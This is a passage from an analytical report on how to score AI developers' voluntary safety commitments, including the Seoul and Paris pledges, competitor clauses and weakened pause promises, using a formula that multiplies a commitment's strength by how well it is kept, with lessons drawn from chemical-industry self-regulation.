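*xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, from AI Lab Watch, objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with the kind of misalignment that could cause a catastrophe. The LessWrong version adds that xAI did not disclose whether its model had met the threshold for restricted queries, and that meeting it would be little evidence of safety.

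It is debatable whether the August text was weaker. The draft's blank threshold couldn't bind anyone, so in one sense any number was an improvement. But the draft had pointed towards testing for dangerous knowledge, with an example threshold below the experts' average, while the August text's criterion for misuse measured only how often a model answered forbidden questions. SaferAI found the August text vaguer in several places and gave it a slightly lower score, which seems fair.

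xAI has since replaced that document twice. In December 2025 xAI (2025) issued a framework that sorts model behaviour into three groups: vulnerability to abuse, worrying tendencies such as deception, and capabilities with both harmless and harmful uses. The version from xAI (2026) dated 30 June keeps this scheme and borrows terms from the EU Code of Practice. The Future of Life Institute, whose evidence stopped just before the June version, found no procedure at xAI linking a breached threshold to a decision about deployment.

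### Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta

According to the Future of Life Institute's July 2026 index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally when a model approaches a red line. Some cite what their competitors are doing.

OpenAI's original Preparedness Framework, a beta version from December 2023, barred it from deploying a model whose risk remained above "medium" after safeguards, and from further developing one that remained above "high". The April 2025 version lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has really changed, then announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards stronger than the other developer's. These conditions make the clause narrower than Anthropic's competitor clause, since OpenAI can't relax a safeguard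 just because it is unsure about its rivals.

Google DeepMind warned in version 2.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework (February 2025) that it might adopt the protocols only if others in the field adopted similar ones. It released version 3.0 in September 2025. The Future of Life Institute credits Google DeepMind with extending the framework to manipulation, misalignment and models used only inside the company, but urges it to "reverse the backsliding on pause commitments". A framework can therefore become broader while its commitments become less firm, and a single overall score may hide both changes.

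Meta's February 2025 promise to stop development applied only to a model that would "uniquely enable" a threat scenario. Once another company has released a model with the same dangerous ability, Meta could argue that its own model doesn't uniquely enable the threat, so this condition could work like a competitor clause even though it doesn't mention competitors.

### Moving the goalposts or learning from experience

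Reviewers for the July 2026 index call these changes a "moving goalpost" and say they have "undermined safety frameworks across the board". Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* says the findings suggest that the voluntary system has begun to erode before governments have built a lasting alternative.

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy drew especially strong reactions because many people had treated the policy as the model for the industry. Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought the company had broken its commitments, and that some had stopped believing any AI company's safety promises.

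When Anthropic (2026) released the new version, it argued that the old policy had achieved some of its aims, because the need to comply had pushed the company to develop better filters against dangerous requests, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind had adopted similar frameworks within months. But three things had not gone as it hoped.

The thresholds turned out to be ambiguous. Anthropic's models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing them doesn't prove that the risk is high. Anthropic supported a longer laboratory trial, but it was also inconclusive, and more powerful models are available before such studies finish. The company applied the stricter safeguards as a precaution, but it found the evidence too uncertain to make a strong case for other companies and governments to do the same.

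Governments had also acted more slowly than Anthropic expected. Some of the safeguards needed for future models may be impossible for any single company to put in place. According to a RAND report that Anthropic cites, security against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible" and will likely require help from national security agencies. Anthropic could have defined the higher safety levels so that they were easy to meet, but thought this would defeat the purpose of the policy.

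Anthropic's main argument is that if a careful developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace, and the developer that paused can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an Anthropic executive telling *Time* that it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments … if competitors are blazing ahead".

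This is a serious argument, but it applies when rivals are close behind and careless. Anthropic concedes that this situation had not yet arisen, and the footnote in version 2.2 already allowed for it. The argument therefore supports an exception for that situation better than it supports dropping the pause when Anthropic doesn't know what its rivals are doing.

Anthropic restructured its policy before its models reached the higher levels, and this timing fits both interpretations. A company that wanted to escape a burdensome promise without breaking it would act then, but so would an honest company that no longer expected to keep the promise, since waiting would mislead everyone who relied on it.

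Later conduct helps somewhat in choosing between them. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that on 30 November Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, and may extend the delay if it isn't satisfied by January. The chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no specific incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026) quotes him as saying that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety".

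So Anthropic paused alone, nine months after it dropped its general promise to do so. This is evidence against the most cynical view of the revision. But a six-week delay is a much smaller sacrifice than an open-ended pause, and Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% on the news. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He wants legislation to block models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety, which would require every company to do roughly what Anthropic no longer promises to do alone.

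### Which version to grade

An assessor has to choose which version of a commitment to score, such as the current text or the text in force when the company signed.

Suppose an ideal framework has 20 equally important provisions. A company's policy includes ten of them when it signs, giving it a strength of 50%. The company later drops four and follows the remaining six. The table shows its score, which is strength multiplied by observance, under each rule.

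| What happens next | Current text | Text at signing |
|---|---|---|
| No model triggers the four dropped provisions | 30% | 50% |
| A model triggers all four, and the company does not act | 30% | 30% |
| A model triggers all four, and the company acts as it first promised | 30% | 50% |
| No model triggers them, and the company adds three new provisions | 45% | 50% |

Grading the current text shows what the company promises today and gives credit for improvements. But it makes a company that weakened its policy from 50% to 30% look the same as one that never promised more than 30%. It also ignores restraint that goes beyond the text, so Anthropic's delay in November would not count.

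Using the text at signing fixes the last problem, but the company in the first row then keeps its full 50% despite having publicly withdrawn four of its promises. An assessor could count the withdrawal as a failure, but the score would then fall to 30%, the same as under the current text.

The assessor also often lacks a suitable text to use. Most of the Seoul signatories had no safety framework when they signed. The assessor could use each company's first published framework instead, but xAI's was a draft with blanks in it, and a company that started with a weak document would have little to weaken. Even Anthropic's original text is disputed. A contributor to a LessWrong discussion, *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit*, argued well before version 3.0 that the policy had never strictly required a pause. On that view, Anthropic gave up less in 2026 than its critics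 thought.

The Seoul text is a more stable baseline. Its promise to hold back a dangerous model makes no exception for what competitors do, so a framework that includes one is hard to reconcile with that promise. But the text also lets companies change their approach if they explain why, so including such an exception isn't clearly a breach.

A third option is to grade the current text and record each weakening as a separate event. Each entry would give the date, the old and new wording, the company's reason, and whether any of its models was close to triggering the provision. This seems the best of the three options because the score stays current and readers can still see, for example, that a company now scoring 30% used to score 50%.

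The assessor should not also subtract marks for the change, because the lower strength score already reflects it. A record of such changes is more useful for forecasting. If a company has repeatedly relaxed requirements shortly before they applied, its remaining untested promises are less likely to last until they are needed.

A record of weakenings, like a tally of reported breaches, would favour companies that disclose little, and the assessor would have to allow for that. Anthropic publishes a change log and, for most of its recent versions, a marked-up copy. Stelling and colleagues point out that outsiders can't easily tell legitimate adaptation from weakening without change logs and reasons for the changes.

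### When one company's pledge depends on another's

Unlike an unconditional pledge, a pledge with a competitor clause cannot be scored company by company, because whether it binds one company depends on what the others do.

Suppose five companies of equal size have each pledged to pause if a model becomes too dangerous, and each has a 90% chance of keeping its pledge. If the pledges are unconditional, the expected coverage is 90%. One company may well break its pledge, but the other four still pause.

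Now suppose that each pledge holds only if all five companies would keep theirs. One unwilling company then releases the other four. If the chances are independent, the probability that all five are willing is:

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.59

Coverage is 100% if all five companies are willing to pause and zero otherwise, so the expected coverage is about 59%. The clause has removed about a third of the coverage, even though no company has become less willing to pause. A looser clause, under which the pledges hold as long as at least four of the five companies are willing, reduces coverage much less.

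| Pledge | Expected coverage | Chance that nobody pauses |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | 90% | 0.001% |
| Holds if at least four of the five are willing | 85% | 8% |
| Holds only if all five are willing | 59% | 41% |

The effect grows with the number of companies. With 20 companies and the strictest clause, expected coverage would be only 12%.

Assuming that the companies decide independently is pessimistic. They face similar commercial pressures and see similar evidence of danger, so they would probably tend to be willing or unwilling together. If they always made the same choice, expected coverage would return to 90%, even with the strictest clause.

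Other assumptions are too optimistic. The calculation gives every competitor a 90% chance of being willing to pause, but four of the nine leading developers have no published framework. If the clause covers even one rival that would never pause, coverage falls to zero. The companies must also know whether the others are willing. If they could get convincing evidence only half the time, and treated its absence as a reason not to pause, the 59% figure would fall to about 30%.

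A competitor clause might help if companies are unlikely to keep unconditional pledges. Anthropic's argument implies that this is the case when keeping a pledge means falling behind careless rivals. If each of five companies independently had a 90% chance of honouring a conditional pledge, expected coverage under the strictest clause would be 59%. This is higher than the expected coverage from unconditional pledges whenever companies would keep those less than 59% of the time. If they had only a 50% chance of keeping them, for example, expected coverage would be 50%.

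Anthropic's promise to delay while it has a clear lead doesn't depend on its rivals being careful, and the company has to publish its risk reports whatever they do. The discount should therefore apply only to the part of a framework that depends on competitors.

Recent proposals for a general pause come closer to the strictest case. Anthropic and OpenAI say they want it to be possible to slow down or halt work on the most advanced models, and the head of Google DeepMind has also spoken in favour of a pause. No company has committed to stop first, and the Future of Life Institute notes that these proposals would take effect only if well-resourced companies in several countries, including the United States and China, stopped at the same time on the same verifiable terms.

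Competitor clauses can also lower standards gradually. Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure risk relative to their competitors, and warned that this could let standards slip across the industry. If one company relaxes a safeguard, a second can cite the first as its reason for doing the same, and a third can cite both. Each would be following its own framework, so an assessor who graded them separately would find no breach.

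## Whether a thin or broken commitment should count as coverage

Before adding up commitments, an assessor has to decide how to treat weak and broken ones. A company can follow its framework to the letter and still have promised very little, while one that breaks an ambitious promise can still take more care than one that keeps an easy promise. The assessor could count every signature, count only commitments that pass a minimum standard, give each commitment partial weight, or sort commitments into classes and give no single figure. All four rules can handle a strong promise that a company keeps, so weak and broken promises are a better test of the rules. A declaration from November 2026 is an example of a weak one.

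### The Paris Call

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security came out of a meeting hosted by French President Emmanuel Macron on 9 November 2026. *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists ten companies that signed it: Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Mistral, Cohere, Hugging Face, Black Forest Labs, Domyn, Sakana AI and Synthesia. Google and Meta did not sign it.

Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) commits developers of frontier models to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks, and to build mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training and internal use. Other passages are looser. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", with another "as appropriate" in the same sentence. They commit to "working on" a clear governance structure.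 The signatories also recognise the value of exploring whether a cooperation mechanism for incidents would help.

The Call has no deadlines and no common limit on risk, and the French safety group CeSIA said it lacked teeth. Even the promise about shutdown, which has no qualifier, is hard to break, because a signatory that has built no shutdown mechanism by 2028 can reply that it never gave a date. The duties also apply only to developers of "frontier models", a term the text doesn't define. Synthesia, which makes AI video, and Hugging Face, which mainly hosts other people's models, may therefore have to do very little.

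It is unclear how many companies signed the Paris Call. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists ten companies and six governments, and says the Call remains open to new endorsements. The Dutch government's list, published a day later, has nine governments but only nine companies, as it omits Sakana AI. The wording also differs, since the Dutch text and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) include verification among the areas that urgently need results, but the Canadian text does not.

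Five of the ten companies had already signed in Seoul. Pooling the two lists would raise the number of companies counted as having a safety commitment from 20 to 25, although the Paris text does not oblige the five newcomers to set a threshold or hold back a model.

### Five cases that separate the rules

The table shows how each rule treats five kinds of company. The minimum standard here is a published framework with capability thresholds and firm conditions for halting, and no proven serious breach. An assessor could choose a different standard.

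| Case | Count every signature | Minimum standard | Count in part | Separate classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vague promise, kept | 1 | 0 | A small fraction | Weak, kept |
| Strong promise, broken | 1 | 0 | A fraction that depends on the breach | Strong, broken |
| Signature, no framework | 1 | 0 | 0 | Nothing published |
| Good practice, no signature | 0 | 0 | 0 | Listed outside the count |
| Framework that the law requires | 1 if the company signed | 1 if the framework passes | Same as a voluntary one | Marked as a legal duty |

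A company may keep a promise that is vague. Cohere's framework, for example, has no capability thresholds. Counting Cohere in full puts it level with Anthropic, while a minimum standard removes it from the count. But it is hard to decide where to set the minimum. xAI's statement that it "may" shut down a dangerous system passes if the standard requires only a policy on halting, and fails if it requires a firm one. With 20 signatories, that choice changes coverage by five percentage points. A company that knows the standard can also write just enough to pass it.

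Partial counting multiplies the strength of a company's commitment by the share of its promises that it keeps. A company with a strength of 80% that keeps a quarter of its promises scores 20%, the same as a company with a strength of 20% that keeps all of them, although the first needs enforcement and the second needs a better framework. The method also assumes that breaches can be averaged. Suppose a company runs every test it promised, publishes every report, and then releases a model that its own framework says it must hold back. It would get credit for keeping most of its provisions despite breaking the most important one. An assessor should give a provision like that much more weight than the others, or report the breach separately.

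Mistral and Zhipu signed in Seoul but have no framework, so they get zero under every rule except the simple count. DeepSeek also gets zero, which seems unfair because it never signed and so didn't break a promise. It is better to record broken promises in a separate class than to give them a negative score, because coverage is a share of the industry and can't be negative.

Google and Meta both publish frameworks with thresholds, but each counts as zero in a tally of Paris Call signatories, while Synthesia counts as one. This makes sense only if the tally is meant to measure promises rather than safety. A company can drop precautions it never promised without breaching any commitment, and others can't rely on them when making plans. Such precautions therefore belong outside the total, but the report should still mention them, because readers will otherwise assume that the companies that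 didn't sign are careless.

Whether to count a framework that the law requires depends on what the total is for. If the total is meant to show how many developers have a framework they must follow, it should include this one, since a legal duty makes the promise more reliable. A total meant to show what self-regulation has achieved should include only what goes beyond the law. All 12 frameworks existed before California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so none began as compliance with that law, though some companies may have anticipated it.

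### What a thin commitment can lead to

The case for counting thin commitments begins with their use as a public standard. Critics could cite the Seoul text, for example, when xAI released Grok 4 without a model card. Companies sometimes use the pledges this way themselves. At the Paris summit of February 2025, OpenAI published an update on its voluntary commitments and pointed to its Preparedness Framework as evidence. (It also called itself a signatory of the Bletchley Declaration, which was an agreement between governments.)

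Thin commitments can also lead to stronger ones. The Paris Call names the Seoul commitments among the efforts that laid its groundwork, and a later text could add the missing dates. Legislators can then make a voluntary practice mandatory, as California did with safety frameworks, because requiring a document that a dozen companies already publish is easier than inventing one.

SaferAI appears to find this at least partly persuasive. Its researchers scored no company's framework above 34%, yet the Canadian government lists the organisation among the Call's civil society supporters.

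These are good reasons to want companies to sign and to keep a public list of those that have, but weaker reasons to count a thin commitment as coverage today. Most of a thin commitment's value is that it might later be strengthened, and an assessor can count the stronger version once it exists. If the assessor has already given the thin version full credit, a company gains no further credit by strengthening it.

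### The chemical industry's experience

Critics object that a company gives up nothing by making a thin commitment, and that such commitments let a careless company share a careful one's reputation. The chemical industry provides the best-studied test of this. In 1984, a disaster at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Five years later, the main US trade association for chemical manufacturers created a programme called Responsible Care, which every member had to join.

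The programme was much like today's safety frameworks. Its codes contained more than 100 management practices, but companies set their own targets. A company that had to pursue "ongoing reduction of wastes and releases" could comply by redesigning its production process or by using less office paper. Chief executives signed an annual self-assessment, and no outsider had to check it. When King and Lenox studied the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), the association had never expelled a member for failing to follow the codes.

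King and Lenox used the emissions reports that US law requires from manufacturers, for 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, then compared each facility's emissions with the amount expected for its size and type of production. Firms that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members, and members improved more slowly than non-members after the programme began.

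The finding that members improved more slowly is less certain. It was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms. That method relies mainly on firms that joined or left during the period, and there were few of those. King and Lenox were more confident that membership had not sped up improvement. Their explanation is that a shared code can act as a "smoke screen". Firms would otherwise respond to public pressure in their own ways, and outsiders could tell them apart. The code makes them look alike, which benefits the worst performers most.

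The whole industry cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Non-members improved faster after 1990 than before, while members improved at the same pace as before. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have helped non-members more than members, perhaps because it drew attention to the firms that had not joined. If AI pledges worked the same way, part of their effect would appear at companies that an adjusted count scores as zero.

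Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, in *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, tried to determine whether joining itself affects pollution. Firms choose whether to join, so members may differ from non-members in other ways that affect pollution. The researchers therefore looked for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant they were measuring. For example, if local pressure forces a company to clean up its plant in New Jersey, joining becomes cheaper for the whole company, but the pressure has no direct effect on its plant in Louisiana.

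With this correction, members' plants still did not reduce their pollution relative to output (approximated by the number of employees) any more than comparable plants did. In several versions of the analysis, members' toxicity-weighted air pollution rose by 7–9% relative to the others, enough to cancel about a year of the industry's normal progress. The published version, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?* (2013), used a larger sample of 3,278 plants. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) list it among the studies that found such programmes counterproductive, but also cite others that found voluntary programmes quite effective.

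The same programme did better on safety. *Does industry self-regulation reduce industrial accidents?*, by the same two researchers, Finger and Gamper-Rabindran, examines whether members had fewer serious accidents, and later literature cites their work as evidence that self-regulation can improve members' performance. An accident can ruin the firm that has it, whereas the public shares the harm from steady pollution, so a firm has more reason to keep a promise about accidents. Membership may therefore have improved safety without reducing pollution, and a single score for each member would hide this difference.

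Responsible Care became stricter over time. In 2002 the industry responded to critics by citing a new management system and a mandatory security programme with outside verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). Independent certification became mandatory for all members in 2005, as *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* records. So a thin commitment can be strengthened, but here it took 16 years. Published evidence of failure seems to have helped. In the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, King cites a federal report that credited his and Lenox's work with a direct role in the improvement. Counting every member as a success would have given the industry less reason to change.

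The comparison with AI is imperfect. King and Lenox found that dirtier firms were more likely to join, but the Seoul signatories include both the highest and the lowest scorers in the AI Safety Index. AI also has no equivalent of the emissions reports, so an assessor can discover that a signatory's framework is vague but can't measure whether signing made its models less dangerous.

Outsiders can also infer less from the name on the pledge than they might expect. *Voluntary Codes*, a book on such programmes, notes that Responsible Care was much more rigorous in some countries than in others, and that many national associations did not require their members to join.

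### Why easy promises have good records

A count that gives more weight to kept commitments favours companies that promise little. Political scientists debated a similar issue with treaties in the 1990s. One group had found that states generally comply with international agreements, and that punishment explains little of this compliance. They argued that when states fall short, the usual causes are ambiguous wording, limited capacity or changes beyond the government's control, and that the remedy is help rather than sanctions.

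Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the good news about compliance good news about cooperation?*, accepted the finding that compliance was good but disputed what it meant. They imagined a school board member who wants to know whether cutting rehearsals has harmed the district's orchestras. She finds as few wrong notes as in a district that made no cuts and concludes that rehearsals are useless. But the orchestras may have switched to easier pieces. States likewise choose which treaties to sign, and they rarely negotiate one they expect to break.

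On this view, the important feature of a treaty is its *depth*, meaning how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. As a treaty gets deeper, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of cooperation. Downs and colleagues illustrated this with two states whose tariffs would otherwise be 100%. In their model, the threat of two periods of retaliation can sustain a treaty that cuts tariffs by 5%, but even permanent retaliation can't sustain a cut of more than about 37%.

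The historical examples fit the model fairly well. The Washington Naval Treaty of the 1920s was among the most ambitious arms agreements ever made, and it also had the most violations. Japan's battleship *Yamato* was 95% heavier than announced, a gap that unclear wording can hardly explain. Trade rules deepened over the following decades, but enforcement grew with them, and the World Trade Organization made retaliation against violators close to automatic. This gives some reason to doubt that thin AI commitments will deepen by themselves. The examples are not conclusive, however, because nobody can observe what states would have done without a treaty.

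Judging the Seoul commitments by depth, meaning how much they changed what companies did, might give Anthropic less credit than Amazon, the reverse of their order in SaferAI's scores. Anthropic and OpenAI already had frameworks before the summit, so the promise to publish one changed little for them. It may have changed much more for Amazon or Nvidia, whose frameworks are weaker but came afterwards. Downs and colleagues suggest using conditions at the time of signing or the earlier trend to estimate what would have happened without the commitment. Both methods are crude for companies whose models change every few months. Adjusted coverage is better understood as a measure of the commitments now in place, whatever produced them.

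*Compliance & Effectiveness in International Regulatory Cooperation* (Kal Raustiala, 2000) distinguishes complying with a rule from the rule having an effect. Either can happen without the other. If a company promises ten new safeguards and builds six, it has broken its word but made six improvements. If another promises one safeguard that it already has, it keeps its word and changes nothing. This distinction is the main argument for giving a broken commitment some credit. The argument applies to promises that a company can fulfil in part, such as running tests or hiring security staff, but not to a promise to hold back a dangerous model.

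### Whether counting pledges delays regulation

The number of signatories can also influence politics. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) ran experiments with voters, environmental activists and government officials in the United States. They told participants about voluntary environmental programmes, then measured their support for regulation. Relatively modest programmes reduced support for stricter rules in all three groups. The effect was strongest when every company in the industry had joined. In a 2017 version of the paper, Malhotra and colleagues reported the effect only when nearly all companies had joined.

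A simple count can therefore do harm. In the experiments, statements like "Every leading company has signed" reduced demand for regulation, and such a statement can be true even if several of the companies never publish anything. An organiser who wants the most signatures has a reason to ask for less, because a weaker text is easier to sign.

Delay is not always bad. The economic model in *Private Politics and Public Regulation* implies that self-regulation causes delays but saves administrative costs. *Regulation, Public Attitudes, and Private Governance* notes that replacing some regulation with private efforts might benefit society, as long as the efforts are genuine.

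It is also unclear how far the experiments apply to AI. They concerned environmental rules, and several US states passed AI safety laws even after most leading developers had signed commitments in Seoul. The Paris Call is less likely to have this effect because only three of the nine leading developers signed it.

### How other fields count

Organisations that track health care, marine reserves and corporate climate targets have chosen different rules for cases where counts of services, areas or pledges are poor measures of quality.

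Health researchers used to measure coverage as the share of people in need who received a service. *Effective coverage* counts a weak service only in part. It multiplies that share by the quality of the service, meaning the fraction of the possible health gain that patients obtain. The difference can be large. In a 2023 report, the World Health Organization estimated that 42% of adults with hypertension received treatment but only 21% had it under control.

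This health measure is the closest analogue to adjusted coverage. A doctor can measure a patient's blood pressure to see whether the treatment worked, but nobody has a comparable way to measure how much risk an AI framework removes.

Governments can declare a marine protected area and still allow industrial fishing in it. *The MPA Guide*, published in *Science* in 2021, therefore classifies each area on two scales. One tracks its stage of establishment, from proposed to designated, implemented and actively managed. The other rates how strictly the rules protect it, from minimal to light, high and full. In 2024, protected areas covered about 8% of the ocean, but the Marine Conservation Institute classed slightly under 3% of the ocean as fully or highly protected.

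The two scales correspond well to observance and strength. An AI company's framework could be proposed, published or fully operating, and its requirements could range from minimal to strict. A strict framework that exists only on paper would then be classed differently from a loose one in full operation. The marine figures also show that a classification can still produce a headline number. The institute can add up the top two classes, and a reader who disagrees with the cut-off can add up different ones.

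The Science Based Targets initiative, which checks companies' plans for cutting emissions, let companies announce that they would set a target and gave them 24 months to submit it. In March 2024 it marked the commitments of more than 200 companies as removed because they had missed the deadline. Microsoft lost its commitment to set a net-zero target but kept a shorter-term target that the initiative had already approved, so the removal applied to one commitment rather than to the whole company.

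Companies that never published a framework are still listed as signatories to the Seoul commitments 22 months after the deadline. Removing them would make the raw count more accurate and take almost no effort, since anyone can check whether a document exists. But public removal could look worse than never having signed, which might discourage cautious companies from joining. A label such as "framework overdue" would carry less stigma and let a late company regain good standing.

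Removing companies from the list also can't deal with weak commitments, because it requires a date or a specific duty that a company can miss. The Paris Call has no dates, so its signatories could stay on the list forever.

### Choosing a rule

Reporting signatories in separate classes loses the least information, so it is the best starting point. The Seoul signatories divide fairly easily. On METR's checklist, six have a framework with all nine elements, six have one that lacks at least one element, and eight have not published the framework they promised. Readers can then see how much of the total depends on each group. A second column would list evidence of breaches and mark disputed allegations as disputed.

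Sorting companies into classes is less useful for comparing years or weighting companies by their computing power. Partial credit is the most defensible way to get a single figure for those purposes, as long as a company with no framework gets zero. Otherwise, a company can get credit just for signing, as it does in the AI Safety Index. A minimum standard works better as a check on the result. If coverage looks high under partial credit but almost no company would meet a reasonable minimum, most of the total comes from small credits for weak commitments.

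Five companies that each score 20% count as one full company in the total, but five weak frameworks don't protect anyone as well as one strong framework would protect a single company's users. The problem is worse with severe risks, because a dangerous model from one careless developer can harm people everywhere, however good the other developers' frameworks are. Lenox (2004) makes a related point in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, that the whole industry's reputation often suffers when self-regulation fails. The classes should therefore appear next to any single figure, so that readers can see which developers have no meaningful commitment.

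Under this approach, the Paris Call is in a separate class and adds nothing to the total. That would change if a signatory published a dated plan for its shutdown mechanisms, or named the evaluators it will admit and the models they will test, because outsiders could then check whether it kept its promise.

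## Calculating adjusted coverage

To give partial credit, an assessor needs four numbers for each company: its weight in the industry (*w*), whether it signed (*c*, which is 1 or 0), the strength of its commitment (*s*) and its observance (*o*). Strength and observance both run from 0 to 1. The two kinds of coverage are then:

Nominal coverage = Σ*wc* / Σ*w*

Adjusted coverage = Σ*wcso* / Σ*w*

The symbol Σ means "add this up over all the companies". With equal weights, *w* is 1 for every company and Σ*w* is the number of companies. Companies that didn't sign add nothing to the numerator but still count in the denominator, so the assessor has to decide which companies make up the industry before calculating anything.

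Dividing adjusted coverage by nominal coverage gives the average worth of a signature. For the four imaginary developers introduced earlier, that is 37.5% divided by 75%, or one half. Reporting this figure too helps show whether adjusted coverage is low because few companies signed or because their commitments were weak or poorly observed.

### Why multiply?

Suppose an ideal framework has 20 equally important requirements. A company adopts ten of them, so its strength is 0.5, and carries out six of those ten, so its observance is 0.6. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.3, which is the share of the ideal requirements that the company carries out (six of 20). This method works provided that both scores are true shares.

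An assessor could combine the two scores in other ways. The minimum takes whichever score is lower. The geometric mean is the square root of the product. A pass mark counts a company in full if it reaches a set level on both scores, and otherwise not at all. Here is how four invented companies would fare:

| Strength | Observance | Product | Minimum | Geometric mean | Pass mark of 0.5 on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
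| 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0 |

The minimum of the two scores does not change when the higher one improves. If a company's commitments score 0.2 for strength, its result is 0.2 whether it keeps a fifth of them or all of them.

The geometric mean ranks companies in the same order as the product, but it raises every score between 0 and 1, with the largest proportional increases for the lowest scores. A product of 0.81 becomes 0.9, and a product of 0.04 becomes 0.2. If a company adopted ten of 20 requirements and carried out five of those ten, it has 0.5 on both scores. Its coverage ought to be 0.25, because a quarter of the requirements are in operation. The geometric mean gives 0.5, which looks fairer but overstates coverage.

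A small change in the pass mark can change the total substantially. SaferAI scored the frameworks of four of the nine leading developers at 20% or more, so a pass mark of 20% for strength alone gives coverage of 44%. Raising it to 21% excludes Google DeepMind and reduces coverage to 33%, and raising it to 22% also excludes Meta and reduces coverage to 22%. A pass mark of 50% gives zero coverage.

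### Multiplying clause by clause

The product can still be wrong if the assessor averages strength and observance across clauses before multiplying them. Suppose a company's framework has two equally important clauses. The company breaks the strong one (0.8) and keeps the weak one (0.2). Average strength and average observance are both 0.5, so multiplying them gives 0.25.

Multiplying within each clause gives a different answer:

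(0.8 × 0 + 0.2 × 1) / 2 = 0.10

The second answer is right, because the company keeps only the weak promise. If it had kept the strong clause and broken the weak one, the averages would still give 0.25, but the clause-level result would be 0.40. In general, a company's score should be Σ*vso* / Σ*v*, summed over its clauses, where *v* is the importance of each clause.

The two methods agree only when strength and observance are unrelated across clauses. Companies probably keep easy promises more often than demanding ones, so multiplying averages would overstate coverage. The White House scores fit this pattern. Wang and colleagues found that all 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps market the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had tested for every type of risk that the commitments listed, and only they were credited with sharing non-public information with the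 government.

Nobody has published the scores needed to do the calculation properly. SaferAI's 65 criteria and the 30 White House indicators divide up different texts, so they can't be used to match a clause's strength with its observance. The averages still limit the possible result. For any clause, the product of the two scores can't exceed either score or fall below their sum minus one, and the same limits hold for the averages if both use the same clause weights. For example, with an average strength of 0.34 and an average observance of 0.80, the clause-level result must lie between 0.14 and 0.34, and multiplying the averages gives 0.27.

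The upper limit is the same as the minimum in the earlier table. The minimum rule therefore gives the result if the company's broken promises were its weakest ones, as far as the averages allow.

### Grades and percentages are not true shares

The argument for multiplying assumed that a strength of 0.5 means half of an ideal framework. Neither published rating works like that.

Letter grades give an order, but American schools and universities have more than one convention for converting them to numbers. The AI Safety Index counts an A as 4.0 and a B- as 2.7, so dividing by 4.0 turns Anthropic's B- for its safety framework into 68%. On a common American percentage scale, a B- begins at 80% and a D at 63%. If each grade is given its lowest percentage on that scale, the five published frameworks give the nine developers an adjusted coverage of 40%, compared with 27% when the grades are divided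 by 4.0. The divisor is also debatable, because an A+ is worth 4.3 and dividing by 4.0 would put it above 100%. Dividing by 4.3 gives an adjusted coverage of 25%.

Each mark behind SaferAI's percentages stands for one of seven verbal descriptions, and the researchers chose unevenly spaced numbers for them, so the percentages are not true shares. With even spacing, a 10 would become 17 and a 25 would become 33, while a 75 would fall to 67. Most companies' marks are at the low end, so even spacing would probably raise most totals without changing any judgement about a framework. On some criteria, Stelling and colleagues also take the better of two alternatives. A company can therefore get full marks for sound evaluations by outsiders even if it runs none of its own, so its score is not a count of the provisions present.

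Each White House score is the actual share of indicators a company met, such as 25 of 30 for OpenAI, but every indicator counts equally. The five that OpenAI missed include a programme to detect insider threats and support for initiatives that help citizens understand AI. A stolen model could do far more damage than a lack of support for those initiatives.

An adjusted figure is therefore more like an index number than a percentage. Readers can use it to compare groups or years scored on the same scale, but it is much less useful for comparing results scored on different scales.

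### A worked estimate for nine developers

The estimate below weights all nine developers equally and assumes for now that every signatory fully keeps its promises (*o* = 1). Signatories without a published framework score zero for strength. The SaferAI scores appear twice, once as published and once divided by the peer ceiling of 54%.

| Developer | Signed in Seoul | SaferAI score | SaferAI score ÷ 54% | Index framework grade | Grade ÷ 4.0 |
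|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1 | 0.34 | 0.63 | B- | 0.675 |
| OpenAI | 1 | 0.33 | 0.61 | C+ | 0.575 |
| Google DeepMind | 1 | 0.20 | 0.37 | C | 0.500 |
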